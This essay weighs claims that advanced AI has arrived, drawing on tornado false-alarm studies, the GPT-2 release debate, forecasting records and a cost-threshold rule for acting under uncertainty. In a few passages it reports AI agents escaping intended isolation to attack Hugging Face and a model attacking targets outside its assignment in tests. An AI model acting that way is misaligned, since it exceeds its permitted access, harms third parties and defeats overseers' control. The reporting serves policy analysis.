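Anyone who declares that advanced AI has arrived should either accept these consequences or explain which premise fails. That explanation is often easy to give, but it usually shows that the declaration was weaker than it sounded.

| Consequence | Main premise | A consistent way to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall towards the cost of computing | The machine does most paid work cheaply and alone | It does well on short tasks but can't do whole jobs |
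| Owners may lose control | It pursues goals faster than people can follow | It acts only when asked, and slowly enough to check |
| Careful owners can still cause harm | It acts on its own judgement | A person reviews each important decision |
| Nobody may simply own it | It has moral status like a person's | It is intelligent but has no interests of its own |
| Owners gain great power over others | Few people own it, and it obeys them | Many rivals have machines as good |

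In their Nature essay, Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors declared that AGI existed but held that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compared language models to an oracle that answers when someone consults it. Their claim gives them no reason to expect machines to pursue goals of their own. It is also little help to an employer who wants to know whether a machine can run a department. Jensen Huang did not explain what he meant by "AGI has arrived", but he has long said that AI will change everyone's job and create many new ones. The two claims are consistent if his AGI can't do most of the new jobs, but then it isn't AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

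A company fails the test if it changes what it says about its system to suit its audience. It might tell investors that the system can do most paid work and tell employees that their jobs are safe. It might sell customers an agent that uses its own judgement, then tell a court that the agent is a tool whose users are responsible for everything it does. Some of these statements may be true, but it is hard to see how they all could be.

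Elon Musk accepts more of the consequences than most. He has predicted that work will become optional and that machines will provide a "universal high income". He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 20%. If he still believes that, then when he announced that superintelligence had "unequivocally" arrived, he should also have said who controls it and whether they can switch it off.

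## False alarms, late recognition and how to weigh them

People who hear that advanced AI has arrived can make two mistakes. A false alarm is treating it as present when it isn't, and late recognition is failing to treat it as present when it is. Trying to avoid one mistake usually leads to more of the other. After 2011, for example, American tornado forecasters tried to issue fewer false warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70% by 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters caught fell from 75% to 58%.

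### The evidence from tornado warnings

In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. He found that each false alarm made the next warning less credible. Tornado warnings are a more realistic test, because lives depend on how people respond and about three-quarters of American warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After controlling for other factors, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect is large, but the evidence for its cause is indirect, since casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored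 it.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on a survey that asked people, within a month of a tornado event, what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The estimate implies that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher goes with about 18% lower odds of acting. But nearly 65% of respondents thought their area had few or no false alarms, and the true ratio did not predict what they thought. It is hard to see how false alarms could have made people complacent if they hadn't noticed them. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

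A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But the average ratio in respondents' counties was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. The survey is therefore weak evidence about places where warnings are usually right.

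Missed events can damage trust too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the National Weather Service's warnings were inaccurate trusted the agency less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. In an experiment described in the science magazine Nautilus, people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Those who got forecasts with many false alarms spent less than those who got accurate ones. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when a safe season was forecast, because they had stopped believing the forecasts.

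Repeated false alarms probably weaken people's response to tornado warnings somewhat, but the studies disagree too much for a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

### How far this carries over to AI

People can argue for years about whether AGI has arrived, whereas everybody can find out within hours whether a tornado warning was right, because the warning gives a place and a time. Anyone can also declare AGI, while a single agency issues tornado warnings. Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado alarms in a region used to them may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. A real arrival of AGI would be more like the dam failure because it would also be unprecedented.

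Carnation, a town downstream of a dam in Washington State, had eight false alarms from its warning system in four years. One resident said she would now wait and check before leaving. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. But the director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared.

AI complicates this problem because the people who declare arrival are often not the people who warn of danger. If early declarations weaken warnings, as Todd fears, a chip maker's false alarm may make people less likely to believe a government laboratory that warns about an AI system that can break into computers. This worry is plausible, but no study seems to have measured the effect.

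### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

AI's best-known alleged false alarm was a warning about misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented OpenAI's GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Headline writers expressed no such doubt, and *The Guardian* told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

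Zachary Lipton, in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, called OpenAI's model good work but ordinary science that any of tens of other laboratories might produce within a month or two. If so, withholding it would achieve little. He also noted that the big news stories coincided with the company's own announcement, and he thought OpenAI had probably planned it that way. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing its research, and complained of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats". The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator* offered a duller but accurate headline: "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator."

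Others thought GPT-2 was a real advance. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* cites GPT-2's score on a test of predicting the last word of a long passage. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, the previous best was 99, and people score 1 or 2.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that copying the model would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, so delaying the release would give everyone some time to prepare. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to copy it, while many of the small groups that might build defences could not. In the end he didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

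OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August, the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. OpenAI's outside partners found some grounds for concern. In one Cornell study, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

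That doesn't prove the warning wrong, since OpenAI had delayed the model partly to prevent misuse and admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. But several other groups could build the same thing, so the delay probably prevented little. It had some value as a rehearsal, though. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* reports that people in AI policy largely welcomed it, even though this model was not especially risky, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for attention. One independent researcher who had copied the model planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company.

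### Safety disclosures as advertising

Critics made the same charge against the laboratories' safety disclosures in 2026. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very capable. It may also gain from regulation if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that suited it.

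The best reply to the charge that such disclosures are marketing is that several of those made in 2026 hurt the companies that made them, and outsiders could check them. OpenAI reported that its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused some training for two weeks, and a senator opened an inquiry into the breach. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run such a test on the full GPT-2 in February 2019.

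Some warnings from AI companies may still be advertising. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities in the same week that it advertised the model's perfect score on a hacking test. A true warning can also sell a product, so the company's motive matters less than what it gave up by issuing the warning and whether anyone else could confirm the claim.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's version is usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but most people now think of them as ordinary phone features.

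Some of this is learning. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but couldn't hold a conversation. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence were right to do so, because they had learned that it wasn't one.

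The AI effect becomes a problem when people drop each test only after a machine has passed it and never say which test they would accept. One way to judge an objection is to check when it was first made. ARC Prize said before Astra existed that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its standard afterwards. A critic who first raised that objection in September 2026 has a weaker case.

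The effect can delay recognition because machines acquire abilities one at a time. Someone who discounts each new ability may never see enough change on any one day to justify a response, even if the change over ten years is enormous.

Other people's calm can delay recognition further. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue that no event before AGI would make it socially acceptable to react. Disaster researchers see similar behaviour. Nautilus reports that after the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, neighbours conferred in driveways and online before deciding what to do.

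### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptics have made failed forecasts, as early enthusiasts famously did. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that text alone would never teach a model, even a "GPT-5000", that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and GPT-4 came out a year later. Marcus can fairly reply that the unreliability he complained of hasn't gone away.

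Systematic records of forecasts are better evidence than hand-picked embarrassing quotations, which are unfair to sceptics and enthusiasts alike. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters had also badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

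The institute now has a standing panel of experts, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert in the institute's June 2026 survey expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey's strict definition required AI to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

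If these experts have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, the 2050 estimate is probably too late as well, but it is hard to say by how much. Benchmark scores can rise much faster than useful output, just as programmers using AI wrote many times more code but released only 30% more software. An expert could underestimate the next test score and still be right about how long it takes to automate a law firm.

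### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived before deciding what to do. Let p be the probability that the arrival is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the cost of failing to act on a real arrival. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F, because acting is a mistake only if the alarm is false. The expected cost of waiting is pL. Acting is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

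p > F / (F + L).

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is as capable as its maker says. One decision is whether to install extra security, which costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if the claim is true. The cost of a false alarm, F, is $1 million. The cost of late recognition, L, is $19 million, since a company that acts in time still pays for the security. The threshold for acting is F/(F + L), which is 1/20, or 5%, so the company should act. Its expected cost of being wrong is $0.7 million if it installs the security and $5.7 million if it waits.

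The other decision is whether to let the model work without human checks. If the company removes the checks and the claim is false, the model's mistakes cost $9 million. If it keeps them and the claim is true, it wastes $1 million on wages. Removing the checks therefore makes sense only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. At a probability of 30%, removing them has an expected cost of $6.3 million, against $0.3 million for keeping them, so the company should wait.

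The company can do both without contradicting itself. It also doesn't need to settle whether the probability is 30% or 60%, because any figure between 5% and 90% leads to the same two decisions.

The harms are harder to agree on than the arithmetic. Someone who thinks the security would prevent only $3 million of damage has an L of 2 and a threshold of 33%, and would wait. At the other extreme, someone who believes advanced AI could kill everyone can make L so large that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. But L should include only the harm the precaution would prevent, which is often a small part of the total and very uncertain.

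F should include any loss of trust in later warnings. In the security example, even if that loss doubled F, the threshold would rise only to 2/21, or about 10%. Fear of losing trust is therefore a weak reason to skip a precaution with little downside, though it could change the decision in a closer case.

The threshold also depends on who pays for the mistakes. If customers bear $8 million of the $9 million cost, the company's own F is only 1, and its threshold for removing the checks falls from 90% to 50%. At a probability of 60%, the company would save money on average by removing the checks, but it and its customers together would lose money.

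### Whether AGI is a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that nothing should depend on whether AGI has arrived. In a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of success nor an immediate effect.

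The first is that technologies change the economy only as people adopt them. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, however capable it is. A country that builds AGI a few months before its rivals would therefore gain little.

They also distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what people let it do. A model may be able to design a medical experiment, but it can't run one on patients unless somebody allows it. On this view, people can keep control of a very capable system by limiting its power, and businesses will have good commercial reasons to do so.

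Finally, they think that definitions of AGI fail in different ways, so people could recognise it only in retrospect, and a company's announcement of it gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. Nobody can check a definition based on effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, on the day a system is released. Testers can run benchmarks that day, but developers can improve the scores without making anything useful.

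In terms of the decision rule, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that L is small. If AGI's effects take decades, a government that recognises it two years late loses very little.

The strongest objection is that some of the largest effects don't depend on adoption by the wider economy. An AI company could use its own model to build a better one, and that one to build the next, before any hospital or law firm bought them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on computing power, cost and data to slow this down, but they concede, "We could be wrong about this", and recommend early warning systems for it. That concession has become more important since. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced that figure and people supervised the work, so it is weak evidence of runaway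 improvement, although runaway improvement would be preceded by this kind of change.

In the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate used their capability to get power that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that OpenAI had designed the enclosure badly. That seems right, but it means that limiting a system's power gets harder as its capability grows.

Neither objection justifies relying on the word "AGI". A system could improve AI research or escape containment without matching people at most paid work, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AGI and self-improvement could come in either order. They have a good case that a declaration of AGI shouldn't trigger anything by itself. But their claim that it has no implications for safety goes too far, because the evidence behind a declaration may show that a system has a particular dangerous ability.

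### Definitions, tests and thresholds set in advance

Both sides can settle their definitions before the results come in. A laboratory can publish the tasks, the human standard, the harness, the amount of help allowed and the number of attempts, and then report every score. A sceptic can say which result would change their mind, as Marcus did in his bet with Miles Brundage. This prevents a company from choosing a definition because its new model meets it, and a critic from dropping a test because a machine has passed it.

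Independent testers need to choose some of the tasks themselves and keep them secret. They need to test whole jobs as well as single steps, and to try to get the best performance out of a system as well as look for failures. They also need the right to publish without the company's approval.

Each decision then needs its own threshold. The costs below are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be.

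| Decision | F | L | Act if the probability exceeds | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report serious incidents | 1 | 49 | 2% | Act |
| Install extra security | 1 | 19 | 5% | Act |
| Prepare help for displaced workers | 1 | 4 | 20% | Act |
| Stop training people for a profession | 4 | 1 | 80% | Wait |
| Remove human checks | 9 | 1 | 90% | Wait |

The probability should also differ between rows, because each decision depends on a different ability. For example, good evidence that a model can hack into a bank is a strong reason to improve security but almost no reason to stop training radiologists.

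For the same reason, experts do better to publish probabilities than to announce that AGI is or isn't here. A yes-or-no announcement forces one threshold on everybody. Weather research suggests people can handle probabilities. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes work by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow warnings of snow and ice that came with a probability.

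Whoever raises an alarm should say publicly when it proves false, and why. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says this openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust. At the time of Trainor and colleagues' study, the National Weather Service had no system for telling people that a tornado warning had been false. AI companies have no such system for declarations of AGI either, but they could start by putting a review date on each one.
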